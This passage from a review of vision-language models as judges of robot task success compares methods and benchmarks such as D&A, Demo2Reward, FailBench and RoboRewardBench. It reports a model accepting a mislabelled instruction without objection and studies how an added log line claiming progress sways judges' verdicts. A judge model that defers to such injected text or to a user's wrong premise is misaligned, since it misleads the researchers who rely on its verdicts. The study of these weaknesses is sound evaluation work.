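Memmel and colleagues trace many false successes to the instruction itself. For example, when they described the folding of a shirt as unfolding, GPT-5.3 wrote its program to score movement instead of pointing out the mismatch.

They call this confirmation bias, meaning that the model accepts what the prompt implies without checking it. They attribute it to fine-tuning on human feedback, which may make models reluctant to contradict users. The example doesn't establish that cause, since GPT-5.3 may simply have produced plausible numbers without examining the shirt. The program would have given the same scores for the correct instruction.

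Their method, Describe and Assess (D&A), keeps the instruction away from the part of the process that interprets the images. It works in four steps:

1. The model receives the frames and the instruction and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. In a separate call, the model receives the frames and the list of objects, without the instruction. It describes every frame. The prompt tells it not to judge what the robot is trying to do, and warns that the robot may do things that make no sense.
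3. In another separate call, the model receives the instruction and the descriptions but no images. It first writes down what the scene would look like if the task were completely finished, and then gives each frame a percentage. The percentages may fall if the robot undoes its work.
4. Software fills in values for the frames between the sampled ones.

Given a video o and an instruction l, a plain prompt computes the scores in a single call as R(o, l). D&A instead computes A(l, D(o)), where D is the describer and A is the assessor. The describer doesn't see the instruction, so in the shirt example it would have no reason to mention unfolding. The assessor would then have to compare a description of a folded shirt with its own definition of an unfolded one.

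In one published example, the robot is instructed to "measure exactly 16g of coffee", and the assessor defines completion as the scale displaying exactly 16.0 g. The robot stops at 14.8 g, and the assessor gives the last frames 92%. This is a sensible progress score, since 14.8 g is about 92% of 16 g. But the attempt failed, and a researcher who counted every score above 90% as a success would misclassify it.

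The assessor can't see the video, so it can't recover a detail that the describer left out. The list of objects is meant to reduce this problem. Without it, the describer might write "the book with an orange spine" when the instruction identifies the book by its title. The list does give the describer some information about the instruction, because the model sees the instruction when it writes the list. Memmel and colleagues still describe the describer as effectively blind to the instruction, since it doesn't know which of the listed objects matter. They also acknowledge that precise distances and positions are hard to put into words.

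### How well D&A works

Memmel and colleagues used three benchmarks. The first is their own and contains 27 successful and 27 failed attempts. It measures ranking with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.67 means the judge orders about 83% of pairs correctly, and 0.24 means 62%. RoboRewardBenchmark uses scores from 1 to 5 and measures the average error, so lower is better. RoboReward, like Robometer, is a specialist judge.

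| Method | Ranking on D&A's own benchmark (τ) | Average error on RoboRewardBenchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| GVL | 0.27 | 1.34 |
| TOPReward | 0.24 | 1.80 |
| RoboReward | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Robometer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| D&A with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| D&A with GPT-6 Astra | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The third benchmark, RBM-EVAL-OOD, comes from Robometer's makers and also measures ranking. D&A with GPT-6 Astra scored 0.71 on it, compared with 0.65 for Robometer. Memmel and colleagues also used the scores to train robots, but the benchmarks test the judge more directly.

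D&A with GPT-6 Astra reportedly achieves the best results on all three benchmarks. On RoboRewardBenchmark, it ties for first with the older GPT-5.5, which also had an average error of 0.63 with a plain prompt and its highest reasoning setting. D&A also had some extra help on that benchmark because its prompt included the 1-to-5 scoring guide and hints for telling a 3 from a 4.

In the 28-model test, D&A's scores rose with model capability, measured roughly by price per token. D&A's advantage over a plain prompt was generally larger for weaker models. It raised τ on RBM-EVAL-OOD from 0.28 to 0.41 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.50 to 0.52 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With reasoning effort reduced, D&A did better on three of four Gemini models, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains.

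Gemini 4 Argon scored highest on RBM-EVAL-OOD, at 0.73, but did about equally well with a plain prompt. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google trained it on this dataset. Their evidence is that D&A still helped Argon considerably on their own new benchmark, and that Google advertises the model for estimating robots' progress. If they are right, public benchmarks will overstate how well the newest models judge unfamiliar robots.

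The ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the method, used Gemini 3.7 Flash on RBM-EVAL-OOD:

| Version | τ |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.49 |
| Plain prompt with a written success criterion | 0.56 |
| Separate describer, no object list, no criterion | 0.34 |
| Separate describer with object list, no criterion | 0.55 |
| Separate describer with criterion, no object list | 0.46 |
| Full D&A | 0.63 |

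Hiding the instruction from the describer makes the judge worse unless it also has the object list. The simplest change, asking for a written success criterion before the scores, provides about half of the total improvement and needs no extra call. The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper's table and text don't match. The scores in the table imply gains of 0.075 from the criterion and 0.14 from the full method, but the text gives 0.18 and 0.26.

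### Tuning the instruction

A researcher who has a few labelled recordings can use them to improve the prompt. Gumbsch and colleagues automate this with Demo2Reward. They start with three to ten successful demonstrations in which every frame is labelled for whether the task is complete. For each frame, they make a clip that runs from the start of the demonstration to that frame, so a demonstration of 100 frames gives 100 clips.

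The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers 1 or 0 for every clip. A second VLM then receives the current instruction, the judge's error rates and some of the clips it got wrong, and writes a new instruction. If the new instruction scores better on the clips, it replaces the old one. After 100 rounds the process stops. The researchers repeat it ten times and keep the best instruction. The score is

specificity + 0.01 × recall

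Gumbsch and colleagues chose the small weight because false successes do more harm than missed ones when a robot learns from the verdicts. With this weight, a judge that always answers 0 scores 1.00, which is better than a judge with perfect recall and 98% specificity. They say the search rarely recovers once it finds an instruction that makes the judge always answer 0, so they run it ten times.

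The published results for four simulated tasks show the effect of this choice. The recall and specificity come from the paper, and the balanced accuracy is calculated from them.

| Task | Recall, before → after | Specificity, before → after | Balanced accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a container | 1.00 → 0.69 | 0.74 → 1.00 | 0.87 → 0.84 |
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.01 → 0.15 | 0.95 → 1.00 | 0.48 → 0.57 |
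| Pull a box with a stick | 0.00 → 0.41 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.71 |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 0.33 → 0.07 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.66 → 0.53 |

With the tuned instructions, the judge produced no false successes on any of the four tasks, but its balanced accuracy fell on two of them. On the square nut task, it missed 93% of the completed states. That miss rate may be acceptable for a reward signal, but it would make a published success rate far too low.

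These figures also come from the same clips that guided the search, so they don't show how the instructions perform on new recordings. Because every demonstration succeeds, the negative examples are all early stages of successful attempts, and none shows a failure such as a cup left on the rim of the sink or a can in the wrong container. Demo2Reward thus shares VOC's weakness, although it reports that robots learned better from the tuned judge than from the original one.

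Some of the tuned instructions are sensible clarifications, such as requiring that the gripper has let go of the can. Others fit the simulator more than the task. The instruction for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot to be visible near the spout. A real kitchen has no such dot, so the judge would reject every correctly placed mug there. An alternative instruction for closing a box requires the robot to lift the box off the table. Another describes a blue stick as red, which apparently matches how the model interprets the image.

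Demo2Reward works without retraining in the strict sense, because the judge's weights never change. It can also work with a black-box model, since the search needs only the model's answers. But with three demonstrations of 100 frames each, the ten runs would require about 300,000 answers, which is much more practical on one's own hardware than through a paid API. The method is not zero-shot, because labels from the task determine the prompt. Each new task needs its own labelled recordings and several hours of computation, so in practice the method resembles AutoEval's trained classifiers more than a general judge.

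## How often model judges agree with recorded outcomes

In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with recorded outcomes for an unusually wide range of robot attempts. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four.

They screened about 30 public collections and kept 14, 12 from real robots and two from simulators. The 2,197 attempts consist of 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes, all labelled by the original collections. About three quarters of the failures arose naturally, when a policy or a human operator tried the task and failed. The rest are mostly mistakes that someone made on purpose or manufactured afterwards from a successful recording. Most earlier benchmarks relied on failures like these, which can leave visible traces, so a judge could do well by recognising how the researchers had produced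 them.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 judges: six general models, five specialists, and two models trained for general robot work. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, came second to Gemini, with an average score of 0.75. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B both scored 0.69. The best specialist, Guardian, scored 0.63, and the two robot-work models scored 0.61 and 0.54. These averages give every source equal weight. Weighting every attempt equally instead puts Gemma ahead of Gemini, 0.76 to 0.74.

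The results varied much more between sources than between the leading models. These are eight of the 14 sources:

| What the recordings show | Attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged errors in grasping and placement | 60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Moving items from one bin to another | 80 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Picking, placing and pushing on a table | 139 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
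| RoboArena policy comparisons | 100 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Stacking, inserting and folding with low-cost arms | 300 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Kitchen-style tasks with deliberate mistakes | 144 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Many skills under remote control | 300 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Assembly on a task board | 124 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the spread to the type of evidence a verdict requires. Judges do well when they only need to see which object moved and where it went. In the bin task, for example, 61 of the 67 failures are attempts that ran out of time. Judges do badly when success depends on contact, such as whether a peg is fully seated. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers based it on looking through some of the errors by hand. They didn't label the attempts by the type of evidence needed, so they couldn't measure the effect.

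No judge exceeded 0.60 on assembly in the main test. With only 124 recordings, the 95% margin of error is about nine points either way, so 0.60 is barely distinguishable from chance. In later runs with less random settings, Gemma reached 0.61 on the same recordings, and 0.65 when the researchers blacked out the irrelevant parts of the image. A change of settings also affected Gemini, which recognised 12 of 30 scripted kitchen failures in the main test and 17 of the same 30 in a later run.

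### A closer view and a second opinion

Cropping the video might help when the detail that decides the outcome occupies only a few dozen pixels. In Navasardyan and colleagues' method, Gemini 3 Flash first receives four frames and the instruction, then draws a box around the region that should show the outcome. It then judges the cropped video with the usual prompt. Recordings from moving cameras, such as those on the robot's wrist, are not cropped.

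Cropping raised Gemini's average balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 63 in about 2,170 attempts. The largest improvement was 11 points, on simulated scenes with a wide workspace and small objects. On two other sources, accuracy fell by four points or more. Accuracy on assembly rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

Gemma also improved when it judged the regions Gemini selected, from 0.768 to 0.787. Blacking out everything outside the box worked almost as well (0.784), while enlarging the crop to the original frame size removed most of the gain (0.774). The benefit therefore seems to come from removing distractions, and enlarging the gripper to fill the frame doesn't help a judge that can't tell whether the gripper is touching a part.

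A majority vote of the three strongest judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone, and cost about three times as much. On assembly, the vote scored 0.55. The overall gain was small even though judges often fail on different attempts. Of the attempts that Gemini or Gemma misjudged, both misjudged only 27%.

### Scores from 1 to 5

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOREWARD*, tested 22 models as judges on RoboRewardBench, a benchmark of 2,831 episodes from 14 kinds of robot. The judge watches a whole attempt and scores its final state from 1 to 5. A 1 means that nothing relevant to the goal has changed. A 3 means that the robot made good progress but violated a major requirement or several smaller ones, a 4 means that it missed one minor requirement, and a 5 means that it met every requirement.

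The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score r̂ and the recorded score r:

mean absolute error = (|r̂₁ − r₁| + … + |r̂_N − r_N|) / N

For comparison, if all five scores were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

| Model | Rank of 22 | Average error over all 23 subsets | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B (specialist) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
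| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B (specialist) | 4 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 7 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 0.92 | 1.06 |

Lee and colleagues made the two RoboReward models by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 scored episodes. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for reasoning about robots and physical space, ranked no higher than the middle despite its training on robot data.

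RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the episodes, with scores from its human evaluators. The other 22 subsets come from demonstrations that nearly always succeed, so Lee and colleagues had to create the failures. In some cases they kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. In other cases they cut the video off early.

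GPT-5 mini analysed the videos, planned the alternative instructions and checked the resulting labels. A person then accepted or rejected each test example while shown GPT-5 mini's explanation. This process may have favoured GPT-5 mini, which finished ahead of the larger GPT-5. On RoboArena, where human evaluators gave the scores, GPT-5 mini fell from second place to fifth, behind both RoboReward models and two open Qwen models.

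As in FailBench, no model was reliable on all tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.40 on one laboratory's picking and stacking tasks and 1.49 on tasks in which a robot pushes or turns objects without gripping them. RoboReward 8B's error ranged from 0.10 to 1.39.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree about specialists

A specialist model ranks first on RoboRewardBench, but on FailBench all five specialists rank below every general model except the smallest. Both benchmarks test RoboReward 8B and Gemini 3 Flash, and FailBench includes 100 recordings from RoboRewardBench. On those recordings, Gemini 3 Flash has a balanced accuracy of 0.86 and RoboReward 8B has 0.71, although RoboReward 8B has a much smaller error than Gemini 3 Flash on the full RoboRewardBench.

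Much of the conflict probably comes from the metric, because a judge can be close to the right score on average and still be poor at yes-or-no verdicts. The 100 recordings consist of 50 successes with a score of 5 and 50 failures, 25 each with scores of 2 and 3. A judge that gives every success a 5 and every failure a 1 has a mean absolute error of 0.75, but it separates successes from failures perfectly. A judge that gives every failure its exact score and every success a 4 has an error of only 0.50, but if a 5 is required for success, it rejects every success and has a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

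The test data also favour RoboReward. Lee and colleagues kept the test's task descriptions out of the training data, but both sets come largely from the same laboratories, and their failures were manufactured by the same process. When the researchers trained the 4B model without the manufactured failures, its overall error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena's natural attempts hardly changed (0.81 with them and 0.80 without). The manufactured examples taught the model to recognise similar examples, but there is little sign that they helped with natural failures.

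To separate the effect of specialist training from that of the underlying model, Navasardyan and colleagues compared each specialist with the model from which it came:

| Specialist | Specialist's balanced accuracy | Original model's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

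Guardian and FailSense are effectively tied with their original models, and the other three specialists are clearly worse than theirs. Guardian beats its original model on the two sources that its own makers released, but without those two it scores 0.596 and its original model scores 0.639. All the original models score well below Gemini 3 Flash, so a specialist's deficit against Gemini comes partly from a weaker starting point.

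Earlier papers also made some specialist models look better than they were by reporting plain accuracy on test sets with unequal numbers of successes and failures. RoboFAC-7B's published accuracy was 80.6% on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures correctly but labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

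A specialist judge may still do well. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Most progress judges learn from successful demonstrations, because these don't need frame-by-frame labels. Robometer also learns to predict which of two recordings shows the task done better, so it can use failed attempts that have no progress score. On recordings from new scenes, its ranking of attempts had a Kendall's τ of 0.64, compared with 0.47 for RoboReward 8B and 0.19 for GVL, the shuffled-frame method.

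Newer general models have caught up. On RoboRewardBench, D&A with GPT-6 Astra has a slightly smaller error than RoboReward 8B (0.63 against 0.67). Memmel and colleagues list an error of 0.85 for RoboReward, which matches the 4B model's result. FailBench's published results include no GPT-6 or Claude model.

### Familiar and unfamiliar robots

Chen provides a cleaner test of what specialist training adds, because RoboJev and the model it was trained from received identical images and instructions. Training raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2% on 268 rollouts from a type of arm in RoboJev's training data. On 459 rollouts from laboratories and robots not in that data, RoboJev scored 78.2% and the original model 79.4%.

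Part of RoboJev's gain on the familiar arm may come from having trained on the same tasks. Two of that arm's tasks, unclipping a cable and placing a ring on a peg, were absent from its robot training. On those 80 rollouts RoboJev scored 92.5%, only slightly above the original model's 91.3%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 96.3%, although they were given only four frames, fewer than RoboJev. RoboJev was also trained partly on labels that these two models wrote.

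Robometer, also included in the comparison, was good at ranking rollouts but poor at judging whether each one succeeded. On the unfamiliar rollouts, which Robometer's own makers had released, it ranked a random success above a random failure 82% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-6 Astra. But with a cutoff at 0.5, Robometer's balanced accuracy was only 59.8%, compared with Astra's 77.8%. A laboratory could probably improve Robometer's verdicts a good deal by using its own labelled rollouts to choose the cutoff.

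Chen's results are also the best available indication of how well the current general models judge, but they can't be compared directly with FailBench's to measure improvement, because the two studies selected different attempts. The current models score 92% to 93% on the low-cost arms, while FailBench's best result for the same collection is 78%. However, FailBench used only attempts by the collection's most successful policy, while Chen included seven policies, and the weaker ones may fail in more obvious ways. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on FailBench's selection from the collection that makes up the unfamiliar set, higher than every model in Chen's test, but FailBench had removed partial successes and a robot with a moving camera.

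Both benchmarks probably make judging look easier than it is in ordinary use. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of their recordings and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous, and Lee and colleagues discarded examples that failed the human check. A laboratory scoring its own experiments has to decide how to handle the ambiguous ones.

### Identifying what went wrong

A model judge may recognise a failure but not identify its cause. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify simulated rollouts as a success or one of four kinds of failure. The task was to pick up an object in a cluttered room. The researchers labelled 200 rollouts from each of three policies and compared the models' answers with their own labels.

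| Judge | π0.5 rollouts | DreamZero rollouts | MolmoAct2 rollouts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 50.5% | 51.0% | 53.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 46.6% | 63.1% | 43.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 44.6% | 46.1% | 44.8% | 45.2% |
| Molmo2 | 27.9% | 37.4% | 19.4% | 28.2% |

The best result for any one policy was 63.1%, and the best average was 51.6%. These figures are not comparable with the accuracies of yes-or-no judges. Guessing among five equally common categories would be right 20% of the time, and a judge that confuses two kinds of failure is marked wrong even though it correctly detected that the robot failed.

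Some of the mistakes would also have produced a wrong yes-or-no verdict. For example, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 labelled more than half of DreamZero's successes as failed grasps. Other mistakes got only the cause of failure wrong. When the gripper touched nothing, the models often labelled the failure as contact with an attempted grasp, and Gemini 3.1 did so more than half the time. A researcher relying on that diagnosis might try to improve the policy's grip when the policy had never reached an object. This confusion matters in more crowded scenes, where Guru and colleagues found that approaching or grasping the wrong object was a dominant failure.

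### Whether judges err towards success or failure

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that judges lean towards "success" when the evidence is ambiguous, based on the written reasoning of Gemma, the strongest model whose reasoning they could read. In one case, a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's reasoning left unresolved whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it, but its verdict was still success. In another, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma's reasoning described the apple as visible inside the bowl. Gemma also relied on one camera view in which a gripper seemed to be holding some grapes, although two other views showed the grapes on the table.

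The researchers read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol, and their own data suggest a more complicated pattern. RoboFAC-7B labels almost everything a failure, so nearly all its errors are rejected successes. If another judge's errors overlap heavily with RoboFAC's, that judge must also have rejected many successes. The published overlaps and balanced accuracies are enough for a rough estimate of each judge's two error rates:

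| Judge | Estimated recall | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.68 | 0.84 |

By this estimate, Gemini leans clearly towards success, GPT-4o leans neither way, and Gemma leans towards failure. Gemma's reasoning suggests that it may tend to judge ambiguous attempts successful, but over the whole benchmark it rejected about a third of the successes and accepted only about a sixth of the failures.

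The paper's claim that more reasoning doesn't help also warrants caution. Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464, but difficult recordings could cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Testing whether reasoning helps would require running the same model on the same recordings with different amounts of reasoning.

Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VISOR*, found opposite leanings in two models that judged the same recordings with the same prompt. They used 1,032 simulated videos, half of them successes, and ran each model ten times. The specificity and balanced accuracy here follow from the precision and recall in the paper:

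| Task | GPT-4.1: recall / specificity / balanced accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash: recall / specificity / balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 0.25 / 0.95 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.43 / 0.58 |
| Pick up an object | 0.54 / 0.84 / 0.69 | 0.84 / 0.46 / 0.65 |
| Put an object in a container | 0.74 / 0.98 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.82 / 0.73 |
| Put an object on another | 0.75 / 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.58 / 0.72 |

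On the first task, GPT-4.1 and Gemini had nearly equal balanced accuracy, although GPT-4.1 missed three quarters of the successes and Gemini accepted more than half of the failures. Gemini often accepted attempts in which the arm nearly finished the task or made the right movements with the wrong object. Four open models labelled every video a success in a small preliminary test, so Saurabh and colleagues left them out of the full study.

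The same model can also score attempts at one task both too high and too low. Lee and colleagues describe how Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored two attempts to pull out a drawer. It gave a 5 to the attempt that left the drawer closed and a 2 to the one that opened it. When they asked the model to describe the video of the failed attempt, its description included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. Its description of the successful attempt ended before the robot had grasped the handle.

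So researchers can't apply one general correction to judges' verdicts. A judge's bias toward accepting or rejecting depends at least on the model and the task, and also on the cutoff if the judge returns a probability. In Chen's test on unfamiliar robots, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were equally good at ranking successes above failures, but at the same cutoff of 0.5, their balanced accuracies were 77.8% and 73.9%, respectively. RoboJev's probabilities on those robots were often too low, which makes it reject successes.

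Moving the cutoff helps only if the probabilities are informative. In Saurabh and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 assigned an average probability of about 98% or more to its verdicts on whether the task succeeded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned nearly 100%. The study also measured how well the models' uncertainty correlated with how far their assessments were from the recorded ones. The strongest correlation for any task was 0.31, and most were below 0.1. A laboratory couldn't rely on the models' confidence to choose which verdicts a person should check.

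### Judging how well the robot did the task

A robot can complete a task in a way that nobody would want. *Task Success is not Enough* raised this problem for model judges in 2024. In one of its examples, a robot hands someone a pair of scissors with the points towards them. A success detector would accept this because the instruction was only to hand over the scissors.

The researchers built 114 test cases from 175 videos of household tasks. For safety, a person performed most of the actions with a grabber tool that looks like a robot's gripper. Each case pairs videos of an undesirable way of reaching the goal with a video of a good one. GPT-4V found fault with 107 of the 114 good videos, nearly always for something that had not happened.

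GPT-4V did much better when it could compare two videos. When shown a good and a bad video of the same task, it preferred the good one in 96% of cases. But when both videos were good, or both bad, it declared one perfect and the other flawed. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a written account of each bad video instead of the images, it identified and explained the undesirable step in 110 of 114 cases. This task was easier because the text had already picked out the relevant events, but the result again suggests that the main weakness is in reading the images.

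Saurabh and colleagues asked later models to grade the quality of an execution as high, medium or low, using the human graders' rules. The highest exact agreement on any task was 48%, by GPT-4.1 on putting one object on another. On moving one object near another, both models agreed with the recorded grade only about 20% of the time. They overlooked hesitation, vibration, unstable grasps and slight collisions, and sometimes graded only the final state. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well do better, though a brief vibration or collision can still fall between evenly spaced frames.

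### Beyond a single arm at a table

Nearly all this evidence concerns robot arms handling objects. Every FailBench source uses an arm with a two-jawed gripper at a tabletop, and only 98 of the 2,197 attempts involve two arms. FailBench includes no humanoids, robots that move around while handling objects, or hands with fingers. Guru and colleagues used simulated furnished rooms, which are closer to a home, but their judges saw one arm picking up one object.

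RoboRewardBench includes a few less common set-ups, such as 19 episodes from an arm on a wheelchair and 73 from the PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, working at a table. Its most difficult subset has 71 episodes in which two arms reach for or unfold a towel. All 22 models had an average error of at least 1.0 on it, whereas on every other subset at least one model had an average error below 0.8. The difficulty could come from the second arm, the soft cloth or the camera, which shows the scene from the robot's own viewpoint.

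These error rates may not apply to walking or delivery robots. Judging them may be easier, since arriving at the right door is a large, visible change. But the recordings may be much longer, and the camera may move throughout. Chen lists long tasks and wrist cameras among the cases that remain difficult even with robot arms.

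## Controlled tests of what changes a judge's verdict

An agreement rate measures how often a judge is right, but not what the judge is responding to. In the bin-moving recordings that Navasardyan and colleagues used, for example, nearly every failed attempt ran out of time. A judge would do well on those recordings whether it checked where the items ended up or treated every slow attempt as a failure. But a judge that went by speed would accept a robot that quickly put an item in the wrong bin.

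Controlled tests separate possible explanations for a judge's verdict by changing one thing at a time. Researchers change only the presentation and check that the verdict stays the same, or change only the outcome and check that the verdict changes. *CodingVBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated video, uses edited pairs of videos because a judge's agreement with people isn't enough to identify the visual evidence behind its verdict. One edit pans the camera across a frozen scene to test whether the judge mistakes camera movement for action.

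### Rewording the instruction

"Put the cup in the sink" and "the cup should end up in the sink" describe the same task, so a recording should get the same score with either. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* on 2,390 recordings of real robots with known progress labels, using 21,673 verified paraphrases, about nine per recording. The paraphrases replace words, rearrange the sentence, or change how it expresses the action and the goal.

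Rewording alone changed the progress scores substantially and sometimes changed the verdict from failure to success or the reverse. Jeung and colleagues describe this instability as widespread and severe in both commercial and open models. It increased as the paraphrases moved further from the original wording, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it.

*TASTE* (2026), a study of AI-generated graphic design, suggests how much accuracy can depend on wording. Six open VLMs chose the better of two designs, with each question phrased in eight ways. Accuracy on a given criterion varied between phrasings with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 percentage points, which is large given that the models' average accuracy was only 51% to 54%.

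A laboratory normally uses one instruction for all its rollouts of a task, so if the wording makes the judge too strict, running more rollouts won't correct the error. Another laboratory with the same robot and a slightly different instruction could get a different success rate.

Jeung and colleagues found that dedicated reward models, which learn from robot recordings with progress labels, were much steadier than general models when the instruction was paraphrased. This is consistent with the finding that specialists were less accurate on FailBench, because a judge can be steady without being accurate. For example, RoboFAC-7B labels almost every attempt a failure, so it would probably give the same answer to most paraphrases. A specialist could also be steady because it relies more on the video, which would be a real advantage, but a paraphrase test can't distinguish the two explanations.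 Memmel and colleagues' describer does not see the instruction, so the wording should not affect its description of the frames, although their assessor still works from the instruction.

### A log line beside the frames

An evaluation system might also pass the judge text from the robot's software, such as plans and status messages. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, tested whether one such sentence can override the images.

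Zhao and Yang used 240 short clips from a dataset in which people had marked whether the robot was gaining or losing progress, with 120 clips of each kind. The judge received the instruction and up to 12 frames and answered "Rising" or "Falling". They then repeated the question with an added log line stating that the robot "is advancing the task" and that the object is moving toward its goal. The control was a sentence of similar length about how the camera had recorded the frames. The log's effect is the rate at which the log line changes correct verdicts minus the rate at which the control sentence does.

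A judge could score well on these clips without considering what the robot did, and an ordinary accuracy test would have missed this flaw. Of the 120 rising clips, 97 came from the start of an episode, but only 3 of the 120 falling clips did. Clip length was also associated with the label. A rule that answered "Rising" for every opening clip and "Falling" for all the others would be right on 214 of the 240 clips, or 89%. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from the frames alone was about 90%.

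Zhao and Yang therefore also showed each judge the frames in reverse order, which makes a loss of progress look like a gain without changing the clip's length. They counted a verdict on a falling clip only if the judge answered "Falling" for the normal order and "Rising" for the reversed one. A judge that relied on clip length would give the same answer both times, so none of its verdicts would count. This is only a partial control, since it tests one reversal of each clip.

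| Judge | Falling clips that passed the check | Changed to "Rising" with the progress log | Changed with the neutral sentence | Changed when asked again without a log | Effect of the log, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 | 6 | 9.5 (3.3 to 16.3) |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 | 5 | 18.9 (11.0 to 28.4) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 | 5 | 35.2 (24.2 to 46.4) |

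When Zhao and Yang repeated the original request, 5% to 7% of the verdicts changed, so a single changed verdict proves little. The effect of the log was clearly larger than this for Qwen and GPT. A log with the opposite claim, that the robot was losing ground, had an even larger effect on rising clips, at 12.5 points for Gemini, 38.0 for Qwen and 56.3 for GPT. Some false statements that the task was complete overturned half of Qwen's correct verdicts but had no detectable effect on Gemini.

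The three effects are hard to compare because each judge passed the reversal check on a different set of clips. On the 56 falling clips on which all three judges passed, the effect was 1.8 points for Gemini, 16.1 for Qwen and 21.4 for GPT. Those clips are probably easier to interpret than the rest, so the smaller effects there suggest that judges rely more on the log when the images are less clear.

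An earlier experiment on judges of generated video supports this explanation. Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, found that a supportive log fooled no judge on real videos. On generated videos in which a person almost performed the requested action, the log led three open models to accept 78% to 90% of the failures. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 14% of those failures with the log and 12% without any text, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol was the most affected of Zhao and Yang's three judges. The two experiments used different questions and videos, and Zhao and Yang ran GPT with low image detail and low reasoning effort. The contrast is still a reason to test each model in the set-up the laboratory will use.

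An accurate log is evidence about what happened, so a judge that uses one is not obviously making a mistake. But researchers want an independent check on the robot. Software that infers success from the commands it sent can report success after the object has slipped from the gripper, and a judge that relies on that report will repeat the error.

This problem may be rare in current evaluations. Among the robot success and progress judges that Zhao and Yang cite, only one receives any text besides the instruction, and that text describes the state of a simulator. Zhao and Yang also used artificial logs and didn't measure the effect on policy rankings or training.

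### Matched successes and failures

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, test both whether a verdict stays the same when it should and whether it changes when it should. They call their standard state-conditional invariance and write its first part as

ŷ ⊥ φ | s

Here ŷ is the verdict, s is the task and everything that happened in the world, and φ is the presentation, such as the visual style or the wording of the question. The formula means that the verdict is independent of the presentation given s. A judge that always answers "failure" satisfies it, so Zhang and colleagues also require the judge to accept a successful attempt and reject a matched failure.

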